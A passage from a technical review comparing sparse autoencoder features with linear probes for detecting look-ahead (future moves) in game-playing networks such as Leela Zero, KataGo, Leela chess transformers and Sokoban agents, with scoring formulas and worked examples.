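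Because of this rarity, a later dictionary study should not rely on the moves that followed in each game to label positions. Most working ladders would have no capture on record, because the defender saw it coming and played elsewhere. A program that plays out the ladder by rule would give better labels, and Du's boards could supply the comparison cases. A feature for the coming capture should be active when there is a ladder and no breaker, and inactive otherwise. Activity on the points where the last stones would land, such as F1 and G1 in the diagram, would be stronger evidence, because a network could signal that a ladder works without representing any of the moves in between.

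### Channels as a ready-made dictionary

Leela Zero's channels are easier to interpret than one might expect, which could partly explain the lack of dictionaries for Go. Du found that many channels keep the same role through long stretches of the network. Some represent the positions of one player's stones throughout, and channel 166 resembles the policy from the first block to the last, so this single channel is a next-move feature.

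The same analysis found patterns that complicate methods that examine one point at a time. Channel 24 in the last block looks like channel 166 shifted down by one row. The shift leaves the top row free for information about passing, which concerns the whole board. The network also stores its estimate of who is winning in checkerboard patterns. A dictionary trained on single points might therefore learn a feature for the move on a neighboring point, or for no particular point. A comparison with future moves would have to allow for such shifts.

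*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) also suggests that ladders are hard to read from Go networks. It trained linear probes to predict which Go terms appear in people's comments on game positions. Of the four patterns tested, ladders had by far the lowest ROC AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Probes did better on a network trained by reinforcement learning than on one trained to imitate human moves, which often misplayed ladders. However, a commentator may mention a ladder that has failed or one that nobody will start, so even a perfect score would not show that the network anticipates a capture.

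### Networks trained to predict the future

Leela Zero learns from the move its search chooses and the result of the game. Other Go networks, including KataGo, also learn from labels for specific later events.

In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a 12-layer network on human games to predict the next $k$ moves, with a separate output for each. For $k=3$, these are the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's following move, the same three plies as in the chess probes. They wanted the network to focus on a longer plan and expected the extra labels to help training. Training on two or three moves instead of one raised the win rate against the Go program Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points, and adding further moves helped less and less.

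Tian and Zhu report accuracy only for the first of the predicted moves, so it is unclear how accurately the network predicted the third. Most ladders run far longer than three plies. Their programs occasionally lost games because of ladders, and Tian and Zhu added a small search module to handle them.

In their measurements, training on three moves instead of one made the gradients 2.41 times as large in layer 11 but only 1.18 times as large in the first layer, which hints that the extra labels act mostly on the late layers. A dictionary for the late layers of a network trained this way could easily contain features for the second and third moves, because those layers have to prepare the outputs for them.

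KataGo's output for the opponent's reply works in a similar way. As Wu describes it, the last step of the policy output computes two maps of the board, one for the current player's move and one for the reply. Training adds the following term to the loss:

$$-0.15 \sum_m \pi_{\text{opp}}(m)\,\log \hat{\pi}_{\text{opp}}(m)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_{\text{opp}}$ is the predicted reply and $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ is the policy target recorded on the opponent's turn, which comes from the search. KataGo uses this prediction only to improve training, never to choose a move. A shorter training run without it ended 74 Elo points lower. In effect, KataGo includes a supervised probe for the second ply, trained together with the network.

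Removing the ownership outputs, together with others that predict the final score, reduced playing strength by 190 Elo points in the same kind of test. Wu explains the benefit with the example of a game lost by misjudging one region of the board. The ownership labels show which region was misjudged, which the result alone does not.

KataGo also receives the results of a ladder calculation in four of its 18 input maps. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. A dictionary feature that predicted these captures perfectly might just copy the input, which is why Du chose Leela Zero instead.

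Information about the future could also come from sources other than labels. In a comment on Du's article, the developer of an earlier Go network describes activations that a Go player would recognize as predicted territory. That network was trained only to predict the next move in human games and never received a result or a score. The developer gives no measure of how well the activations matched the final territory, and much of the predicted territory may follow from the present board, since a point surrounded by safe stones will almost certainly stay with the same player.

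One could separate the two sources by training the same kind of dictionary on two KataGo networks, one with the extra outputs and one without. Features for the reply or for ownership that appear in both networks would not depend on the labels. Wu trained networks without these outputs for the Elo comparisons, so the experiment would need no new training method. For ladders, the second network would also have to lack the ladder inputs.

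### Sparse patterns of stones in KataGo

One study does extract something sparse from KataGo, but from its inputs and outputs. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, wanted to teach human players the shapes that the value network relies on. They chose ten stones on a board, five of each color, and computed the network's evaluation $v$ for all 1,024 ways of keeping some of the ten and removing the rest. The joint effect of a set of stones $S$ is then

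$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ is the board with only the stones in $T$ kept from the ten. Suppose the evaluation is 0 without either of two stones, 0.2 with the first, 0.1 with the second and 1.0 with both. Their joint effect is $1.0 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.7$, the part that neither stone contributes alone. Zhou and colleagues added a second type of effect, for sets in which any one stone is enough, and used an $L_1$ penalty to explain the evaluations with as few effects as possible. More than 90% of the effects were small, and about 100 to 250 per board remained. Professional players recognized some of the resulting shapes, such as a wasted move, but could not explain why certain others favored one side.

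The penalty resembles that of a sparse autoencoder. However, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has one fixed set of directions for all positions, while Zhou and colleagues compute the effects separately for each board and then look for combinations that recur. Their method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can't locate a pattern in a layer or switch it off there. Because every pattern consists of stones already on the board, none can represent a stone that hasn't been played yet.

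The method could still provide indirect evidence about ladders. In the 7×7 example, the white stones on C5 and F2 are far apart, and the stone on F2 decides whether the ladder works. If the network takes this into account, the two stones should have a large joint effect that disappears when the black stones of the ladder are missing. This would show that the network's evaluation depends on the ladder's outcome, but the breaker channel in Leela Zero could produce the same dependence without representing any future moves.

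## How often do the features match what the probes found?

Comparing a dictionary with a probe requires a score that applies to both. A probe makes one prediction for its label, but a dictionary has thousands of features, so researchers first have to decide which feature to compare with the probe, and whether several features together can count as a match.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues developed two such scores on small language models that predict the text of chess and Othello games. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games in standard notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), without any board as input. Its moves are nonetheless legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of almost every piece from its activations, so the researchers knew what a good dictionary should contain. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each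 game on the activations after the sixth of the model's eight layers.

Their labels describe the present board. Chess has one label for every combination of a square and one of the 12 kinds of piece, or 768 in total. The first score, coverage, measures whether each label has a feature of its own:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

$G$ is the set of labels, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is on when feature $i$'s activity exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each label, the formula takes the highest F1 score across all features and cut-offs $t$, then averages these scores over all labels.

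The second score, board reconstruction, combines features. Karvonen and colleagues first search 1,000 games for every feature that is at least 95% precise for some label. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any feature for that label is active, and they compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 1,000 positions, and five features each fire on a different 180 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.18, so the best F1 for this label is 0.31. Together, the five features find 900 of the 1,000 knights, for an F1 of 0.95. The results for piece positions show the same pattern:

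| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

"Random weights" refers to the language model, not the autoencoder. For chess, an appendix table gives lower values for the trained network, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, with no explanation for the difference. With either set of values, the dictionaries contain a lot of information about the board, but less than the probes can read. This information is spread over features for combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a knight on f3.

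The scores also depend on how the researchers trained the dictionary. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures, such as how well the model predicts moves from the reconstructed activations, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction scores. Coverage also improved when the researchers replaced the usual sparsity penalty $\sum_i f_i$ with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowered $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. A low score from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence about what dictionaries in general can capture.

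### When a high score means little

Karvonen and colleagues also scored labels for chess strategy, and here the network with random weights is an important control. The table lists F1 scores for some of them:

| Label | Linear probe, trained network | Best feature, trained network | Best feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
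| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The player could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The feature for en passant, a special pawn capture that is legal for only one move, clearly reflects something the network has learned. The best feature for "could give check" does not clearly reflect learning, because a network with random weights has one that is almost as good. A feature that is always on would also score 0.52 if a check were available in about 35% of the positions. "Could give check" is the closest label in the table to a future move, but it only requires that a checking move exists, not that the player makes it.

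The researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares from the reconstruction score, because early in a game most of these can be guessed from the length of the text alone. Including them raised the score of a first-layer dictionary from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board.

Other studies use the ROC AUC instead of the F1 score. Jiao and colleagues, for example, took the feature with the best ROC AUC for each of 93 chess concepts in Maia-2. A feature that is always on scores 0.5 on this measure, no matter how common the label is. But when the label is rare, a feature can have a high ROC AUC and still have poor precision. Suppose a feature is on for 90% of the squares where the third move lands and for 10% of all other squares. Its ROC AUC is 0.90, but each position has 63 wrong squares and one right one, so only one firing in eight is correct.

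Before training their autoencoders, Jiao and colleagues also averaged the activations over the eight vectors that Maia-2 uses to represent a position. Each feature therefore has one activation value for the whole board instead of one per square, so a dictionary of this kind would need a separate feature for each square where a future move might land.

### Stable discs in Othello

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared sparse autoencoders and linear probes in all eight layers of an Othello language model. In Othello, a player places a disc and flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The probes got better at reading each square's color from one layer to the next. The researchers also identified which squares had autoencoder features with a ROC AUC above 0.7. These were mostly corners and edges in the first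 layer, with more central squares in layers 2 and 4.

They conclude that autoencoders reveal more distinctive features than probes, but they score the probes by accuracy and the features by ROC AUC. Their map for the probes counts the network's own neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's. The difference between this map and the one for the features could come from these choices.

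One of the labels Du and colleagues used, stability, concerns the future, because a disc is stable if no later move can flip it. They computed it from the present board with a simple rule, so a feature that matches it does not necessarily anticipate later moves. In layer 2, the best feature for the stability of one corner square had a ROC AUC of 0.95, higher than any reported in the other layers. But a disc in a corner is always stable, so a corner square is labelled stable exactly when it is occupied. The three corners in the layer 2 list have some of its highest scores.

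The rule as described counts an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable disc, whatever the colors. This is sometimes wrong. If Black holds the corner a1 and White has a disc on b1, Black can flip the white disc by playing on c1. The features also may not track individual discs. One layer 4 feature predicts stability on more than ten squares along all four edges, with a ROC AUC of about 0.83 to 0.85 for each. A feature that measures how full the board is could produce this result, because stable discs accumulate during the game.

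Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may represent edge or corner patterns, and that results differed between two training runs. They report no probe for stability, so the features can't be compared with probe results. This network would also be a poor place to look for representations of later moves, because it learned from games of random legal moves, in which no player follows a plan.

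### Adapting coverage to future moves

Coverage needs only a change of labels to measure anticipation. For a network with one vector per square, let $g_h$ be true on the square where the move at ply $h$ of the principal variation lands. A researcher then chooses the best feature and cut-off for each horizon on one set of games and scores them on another:

$$(i_h, t_h) = \arg\max_{i,\,t}\ F_1^{\text{train}}(\phi_{i,t};\, g_h), \qquad M_h = F_1^{\text{test}}(\phi_{i_h,\,t_h};\, g_h)$$

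The second set matters because there are so many candidates. Lin and colleagues' dictionaries for BT4 have about 490,000 features, so trying ten cut-offs for each gives about 4.9 million candidates per label. Some will match the label on a few hundred puzzles by luck. Karvonen and colleagues describe using separate games to choose and test features for board reconstruction, but not for coverage.

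The scores $M_1$, $M_2$, $M_3$ and so on should also be kept separate. BT4's feature for the target square of its next move has an F1 of 0.88. If the best features for the second and third plies had an F1 of 0.1, the average of the three would still be 0.36, mostly because of the next move.

It makes sense to combine features for board reconstruction too, because a dictionary might have separate features for a rook that will give mate, a knight that will fork two pieces and so on. A precision of 95% is strict for a future event, since even the best chess probe picks the right square for the third move only 92% of the time. A lower limit, such as 80%, would be more reasonable if the researcher sets it before looking at the test games.

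### A worked example

Take 1,000 test puzzles, each with one target square for the third move and 64 squares to choose from. Suppose the best feature fires on 900 squares, and 600 of them are true targets. Its precision is 600/900, or 0.67, and its recall is 600/1,000, or 0.60. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 600}{900 + 1{,}000} = 0.63$$

A feature that is always active would have an F1 of 0.03, so 0.63 is far better than chance. That score alone isn't evidence of anticipation, because a feature that represents the present board or the next move could also predict many third moves.

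The first comparison is with a simple predictor that is given only the current board, such as a linear model that receives the pieces, the squares they attack and the legal moves. The predictor has to be simple because a full chess engine also starts from the current board and can find the third move by searching, so a comparison with it would count all the network's look-ahead as "present-board" information. Bush and colleagues used a similar control in Sokoban by training probes on the raw board.

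The control should also receive everything in the network's input. KataGo's input includes ladder captures, as Wu describes, and two maps of "pass-alive" areas, which a player keeps even without making another move there. A feature for the final owner of such an area could copy the input.

The second comparison concerns puzzles in which the first and third moves land on the same square, as in a series of captures. A feature for the next move is right about the third move in all of these puzzles without representing it. Suppose there are 200 of them, and the feature from the example is right every time. In the other 800 puzzles, it then fires 700 times and is right 400 times. The table adds invented figures for a present-board predictor and a pure next-move feature:

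| | Firings | Correct | True targets | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All puzzles: feature | 900 | 600 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| All puzzles: present-board predictor | 1,200 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| All puzzles: next-move feature | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Different squares: feature | 700 | 400 | 800 | 0.53 |
| Different squares: present-board predictor | 1,000 | 360 | 800 | 0.40 |
| Different squares: next-move feature | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

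In this example, the feature scores 0.53 and the present-board predictor 0.40 in the relevant puzzles, those where a next-move feature would be useless. The feature therefore probably carries some information about the third move. Puzzles that the network gets wrong also need a separate score, because Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead probes do worse on them.

The last step is to compare the feature with a probe on the same puzzles. A chess probe picks one square per puzzle, and each puzzle has one true target, so the probe's precision, recall and F1 all equal its accuracy. The 92% accuracy that Jenner and colleagues report is thus an F1 of 0.92. But their probe also received the first move's target square, which a dictionary feature does not, so a fairer reference would be a linear probe that reads one square at a time. If such a probe had an F1 of 0.80 on all the puzzles, its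 advantage over the present-board predictor would be 0.35, and the feature's advantage of 0.18 would be about half as large.

A feature and a probe with the same F1 may be right on different puzzles, so it is useful to count how often both are right on the same puzzle and to compare the feature's direction with the probe's weights.

### The Sokoban agent's next move

In the studies found for this comparison, only Taufeeque and colleagues scored dictionary features and probes on the same move label in the same network. They trained top-k sparse autoencoders on each layer of DRC(3,3), using the 32 numbers per square in one of the layer's two memory arrays. The dictionaries had 512 to 2,048 features, of which 4 to 16 could be active on a square. The researchers selected dictionaries that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that looked interpretable.

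In the last layer, they identified features for seven concepts. Three describe the present board: the targets, the boxes and targets that remain unsolved, and the solved targets. Their F1 scores range from 90.7 to 98.0 on a scale of 100. The other four correspond to the agent's next move, and the table compares them with linear probes for the same moves:

| Next move | Feature: precision | Feature: recall | Probe: recall |
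|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 93.9 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Down | 98.0 | 79.1 | 86.9 |
| Left | 96.1 | 63.2 | 86.6 |
| Right | 94.6 | 78.5 | 87.4 |

The features are rarely wrong when they fire, but they miss more cases than the probes do. For down, left and right, the features have F1 scores of 87.6, 76.2 and 85.8, against 91.9, 85.0 and 92.2 for the probes. The feature for left is much more precise than its probe (96.1 against 83.5), so part of the difference in F1 may come from the choice of cut-off. The probes may also have had more information, since Taufeeque and colleagues generally trained them on both memory arrays.

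For every concept, the researchers also found a single channel in the network itself that did about as well as the dictionary feature or better. For the four moves, the channels' F1 scores averaged 5.9 points higher than the features'.

These scores apply to individual squares, although the agent makes only one move at a time. For the probes, the label "up" is true on every square if the next move is up. By combining the probes' outputs over all squares, the researchers predicted the network's move correctly in 77.9% of cases on medium levels. They report no such test for the dictionary features.

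The features match the probe results fairly closely, but the comparison covers a single step ahead, so it shows only that a dictionary can recover the agent's next decision.

For later moves, the box-direction probe has an F1 of 86.4 over the rest of the level, but there is no feature score to compare it with because none of the seven concepts is a box direction. The dictionaries may still contain such features, since Taufeeque and colleagues looked for interpretable features by eye and do not report scoring every feature against the box-direction labels. They have published the autoencoders and the probes, so other researchers could score every feature for each number of steps ahead. They would also need a new probe restricted to the same 32 numbers, because the existing one uses 192.

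### The comparison network by network

In the table below, "none found" means that no such result turned up in the searches for this comparison, and "not reported" means that a dictionary exists but no study gives its score against a look-ahead probe. The language model rows are for reference, since their labels describe the current board.

| Network | Probe result | Dictionary result | What agrees | Match |
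|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, DRC(3,3) on 10×10 boards | Next move: F1 85.0 to 92.2 (down, left, right); box directions: F1 86.4 | Next move: F1 76.2 to 87.6 | Next move: network, layer, label and horizon | Next move: features 4 to 9 points lower; later moves: not reported |
| Sokoban, DRC(3,3) on 8×8 boards | Agent and box directions, far above the control | None found | | No comparison |
| Sokoban, ResNet | Box directions: F1 84.5 | None found | | No comparison |
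| Leela transformer T82 | Third move: 92% accuracy | None found | | No comparison |
| Leela transformer BT4 | None found | Next target square: F1 0.88; possible third-move features in one puzzle | | Not reported |
| Leela convolutional network | None found | Good or poor continuation: F1 up to 0.58 | | Not reported |
| Maia-2 | None found | Best ROC AUC for 93 chess concepts | | Not reported |
| Maia-3 | None found | Two features for an enemy pawn's later moves, without scores | | Not reported |
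| Go networks | Ladders named in comments: low ROC AUC | None found | | No comparison |
| Chess language model | Present board: F1 0.98 | Coverage 0.48, reconstruction 0.85 | Network, layer and label, at horizon zero | Present board only |
| Othello language model | Present board: F1 0.99 | Coverage 0.52, reconstruction 0.95 | Network, layer and label, at horizon zero | Present board only |

The two Leela transformers come closest to providing a second comparison, but T82 has only a look-ahead probe and BT4 has only a dictionary. To complete the comparison, someone would have to train a probe on BT4 or a dictionary on T82. Training the probe would be much less work, because Lin and colleagues have already published their code and Jenner and colleagues' puzzle filters can be applied to BT4.

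Poupart's score can't be compared with the score of any look-ahead probe, because his features also depend on a later position. The only probe result for Go comes from *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, where the probe's label is a word in a player's comment, not a move.

An overall match rate from this table would be misleading. Only one row has a directly comparable score for a move, and it covers one step in one network. Averaging that score with those for present-board labels would mostly measure how well dictionaries find pieces.

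The table also contains no case of "tested and absent". To get that result, researchers would have to show that a probe can read a later move from a layer, then score every feature in a good dictionary for that layer and find none that beats the present-board predictor. Combinations of features would have to fail too, because Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed most of a chess board from features that individually matched its squares poorly.

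## Why might a dictionary miss future content that a probe can read?

For moves, researchers have measured a gap between features and probes only on the Sokoban agent's next step, but there are several reasons to expect a gap for later moves too. The dictionary may have lost information, researchers may have overlooked a feature, or the probe's score may be misleading.

### Small components and the reconstruction loss

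A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards it for reproducing the largest parts of the activations, whatever they represent. Suppose each square's activations have only two components, which are independent and point in perpendicular directions. One has size 3 if there is a piece on the square, which is true of half the squares. The other has size 1 on the square where the third move will land, which is one square in 64. A component of size $m$ on a share $p$ of the squares has variance $m^2p(1-p)$:

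| Component | Size | Share of squares | Variance | Readout cost of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A piece is here now | 3 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| The third move lands here | 1 | 1/64 | 0.015 | 0.88 |

A dictionary that keeps only the first component explains 99.3% of the variance but contains no information about the third move. A linear probe on the original activations could still read that move perfectly.

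The last column uses a formula from Deshpande (2026), *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, to measure how much the predictions of regularized linear probes change when a direction with variance $s$ is missing. The formula is $\big(s/(s+\rho)\big)^2$, where $\rho$ is the regularization strength, here 0.001. Losing the third move changes the probes' predictions almost as much as losing the pieces, but adds only about 1/146 as much to the reconstruction error. Deshpande also proves that two reconstructions with the same error and sparsity can preserve different readouts, so explained variance alone can't show whether a reconstruction preserves a future move.

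Real dictionaries have room for thousands of directions, but sparsity also suppresses small components. With squared error and a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best activity for a component of size $m$ is $m - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. At $\lambda = 2$, the piece feature has activity 2 and the third-move feature never activates. A top-k autoencoder would also drop the third-move feature whenever $k$ other features are more active.

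Dictionaries can also easily miss rare components. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found this with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions appeared in 6% of the samples and others in only three per million. Four types of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features, explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k version recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost always the most frequent ones. When all directions were equally frequent, the top-k version recovered 99.9% but the others still found almost none, so rarity wasn't the only problem.

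However, dictionaries sometimes capture rare content. The chess language model's dictionaries had a reliable feature for legal en passant captures, which are seldom available. Future moves may also take up a large part of the activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined 96 channels of the Sokoban network DRC(3,3), 32 from each layer, and classified 59 as path channels, which are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a given direction. A dictionary that explains more than 90% of the variance in such a network's activations probably retains much of the plan.

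To test whether a dictionary loses information about a future move, one can train the same probe on the original activations $x$ and on the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If only the probe on $x$ succeeds, the dictionary has lost that information. If both succeed, the features still contain it, perhaps spread over many of them.

### One feature against a combination

A probe can add up many weak signals, while researchers usually score features one at a time. In DRC(3,3), 20 of the path channels concern boxes, with three to six for each direction. Some predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict more distant moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first has passed. A dictionary could similarly learn separate short-term and long-term features. Each would have low recall for a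 label that covers the rest of the level, but a probe could combine them.

The look-ahead probe for chess combines the activations at two squares, so it can still work if the network marks h4 as the third move's destination differently depending on whether the first move lands on g6 or f7. A dictionary might need a separate feature for each of the 64 possible first-move squares, and each feature would miss most third moves.

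Scoring features in groups should therefore help, but in language models the groups still don't match a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they selected the sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They then trained a logistic regression on these features, usually 16 or 128 of them. Larger groups gave better results.

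They compared these feature-based probes with five standard methods that use the raw activations. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on test data, first choosing from the standard methods alone and then with the feature-based probes included. This "quiver of arrows" approach, as they call it, avoids crediting features for wins that only become apparent on the test data.

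With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding feature-based probes also didn't help when training examples were few or when one answer was much more common than the other.

In one comparison, the result depended on how much of the text each probe could use. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, feature-based probes beat standard probes 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the feature-based probes could use each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the standard probes could also use the whole text.

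In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reproduced the poor probing results on artificial data with known features. This suggests that the autoencoders are at least partly responsible, since unsuitable labels can't explain the result on that data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated several benchmarks with different random seeds and found the 113-task test the most reliable, with scores that varied by about 0.2%.

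Chanin also probed small groups of features on artificial data. The probes reached more than 99% accuracy on simple labels for nearly every trained autoencoder, although the average similarity between an autoencoder's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. High accuracy on an easy label, such as a game network's next move, may therefore be weak evidence that the dictionary contains features for harder labels.

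Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that others would repeat their tests on board-game models, where researchers know more about the true features. The Sokoban network may be an easier case than a language model. Bush and colleagues' probes succeeded using only one square at one layer, so a dictionary for a single layer has enough input to represent much of the plan. The ResNet's plan seems to be spread over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer would probably miss more of it.

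### Information that the network may not use

The probe may also be misleading. Suppose it adds up signals for an exposed king, an open file and a rook that can reach that file, and often predicts the right square for the third move as a result. A dictionary could contain features for all three signals but none for the move itself. If the network never computes the third move, that dictionary describes it accurately. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the present board can detect such a case.

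It is less plausible that a standard sparse autoencoder omits information *because* the network doesn't use it. The loss depends only on the activations, so an unused component counts as much as a used one of the same size and frequency. A transcoder, by contrast, only has to reproduce a layer's output, so it can ignore anything the layer doesn't use, even if a later layer uses it. The dictionaries for BT4's feed-forward layers are transcoders, so information about a future move could pass through a layer without appearing among its features.

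A network may use what a probe reads even if interventions with that probe often fail. In Sokoban, interventions with the agent-direction probe succeeded at best 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues later ran the same type of test on the agent's path channels and succeeded in 53.2% of cases. For boxes, the rates were much closer, at 82.5% for the probe and 86.3% for the channels.

The agent's planned route therefore influences its behavior more than the probe results suggested, and the probe's weights were a poor way to change the route. Taufeeque and colleagues think even 53.2% is an underestimate, because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the cases where it is. At least in this network, a dictionary that omitted the agent's route would miss something the network uses.

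### Features named from their strongest examples

Researchers often name a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most. In chess, these inputs are board positions, and researchers see the third move only if they play out the line. A feature that marks h4 before the knight sacrifice could easily get a label like "open file next to the king". The label would fit the examples, and nobody would check whether the feature predicts the rook's move better than the open file does.

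Similar mistakes occur with language models. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature that identified Italian concepts with a ROC AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones with a ROC AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, which helped because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a period. A feature could match the third move for an equally superficial reason, such as a regularity in the selected puzzles.

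A convincing name for a feature doesn't show that the network has learned the concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on language models with random weights. The features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Features named for the present board could therefore reflect patterns in the input that would survive in almost any network.

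Taufeeque and colleagues found the path channels in Sokoban by inspecting every channel manually, so inspection by eye doesn't always miss future content. Those channels activate along a visible route from a box to a target, while a third move in chess may be marked on a single square. It is therefore more plausible that inspection missed future content in chess. This explanation is also the easiest to test, because the dictionaries for BT4 already exist and a program could score all their features, including unnamed ones, against future moves.

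### Ordinary games and tactical puzzles

The chess dictionaries are trained on ordinary games, but the look-ahead probes are trained on a small set of puzzles with nearly forced solutions. If the network looks several moves ahead mainly in such positions, ordinary games may include too few of them for a dictionary to learn a feature for the third move.

Suppose 1% of the positions in ordinary games contain a forced line of this kind. The third move's target would then be one square in 6,400. If Korznikov and colleagues' top-k autoencoder recovered exactly the most frequent 43% of the directions, it would miss any that appeared in fewer than about one sample in 1,100, including one this rare. This is only a rough guide, because their data had far fewer dimensions than BT4's activations and because the BT4 dictionaries learned from 800 million squares, which would include about 125,000 examples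 of such a target.

A feature can also fail when the type of input changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" with a ROC AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations. A feature learned from quiet positions could work poorly in positions with sacrifices, even if both involve the same kind of future move.

The chess studies described so far provide no direct evidence for this explanation. A researcher could train two dictionaries of the same size on BT4's activations, one using ordinary games and the other using ordinary games plus many puzzles, and compare their scores for the third move on new puzzles. If the scores were similar, the choice of training positions would be an unlikely cause. The issue should matter less in Sokoban because most levels require some planning.

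### Dictionaries with almost random directions

If a search did find a feature that matches the third move, we still wouldn't know whether the dictionary had learned it in training or it matched by chance. Korznikov and colleagues studied this problem in language models by restricting what the dictionary could learn. In their test the network is fully trained, whereas the earlier control used a network with random weights.

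They tried three restrictions. One fixed the decoder's directions at random values. A milder version let each direction move slightly, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. The table gives results for a version of the top-k autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

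| Dictionary | Explained variance | Classification accuracy with one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions almost fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. The dictionary with almost fixed directions was nearly as easy to interpret as the fully trained one, scoring 0.88 against 0.90.

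Korznikov and colleagues overstate the similarity when they conclude that these baselines match trained autoencoders. Their headline figures of 0.69 for classification and 0.73 for editing come from two different baselines. Across three layers of two language models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. They stress that they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not rejecting sparse autoencoders altogether.

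Results on other tasks favor trained dictionaries more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared learned features with those from a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, in tasks such as matching items in formal mathematics. The learned features did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. However, a completely random encoder is a weaker baseline than a dictionary that can still learn within limits, so this result doesn't refute Korznikov and colleagues.

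Part of their argument depends on the number of dimensions. If a dictionary has $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the probability that any of them has a cosine similarity of at least $\tau$ with a given feature is at most

$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, the bound is below $10^{-315}$ for Gemma-2-2B and about $10^{-138}$ for one of BT4's dictionaries, so chance matches with true features can't explain the scores of the almost fixed directions. For a Sokoban dictionary with 2,048 features and 32 numbers per square, however, the bound is about 7%, so a chance match is possible.

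The baselines would be a useful control for BT4, although Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders. In Sokoban, the network's own channels are a more demanding comparison because they predicted the next move better than the dictionary features did. A third-move feature would be more convincing if it clearly outperformed the best feature from a restricted dictionary of the same size.

### Changing what the dictionary learns

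If the reconstruction loss is the problem, one can add a term to it that preserves the information probes read. Deshpande did this for GPT-2 small and reduced the readout error by 10.6 to 11.4% without worsening reconstruction. His term needs no labels, but it gives all possible readouts equal weight. He proves that, in a simplified case without sparsity, such a term keeps the same directions as ordinary reconstruction.

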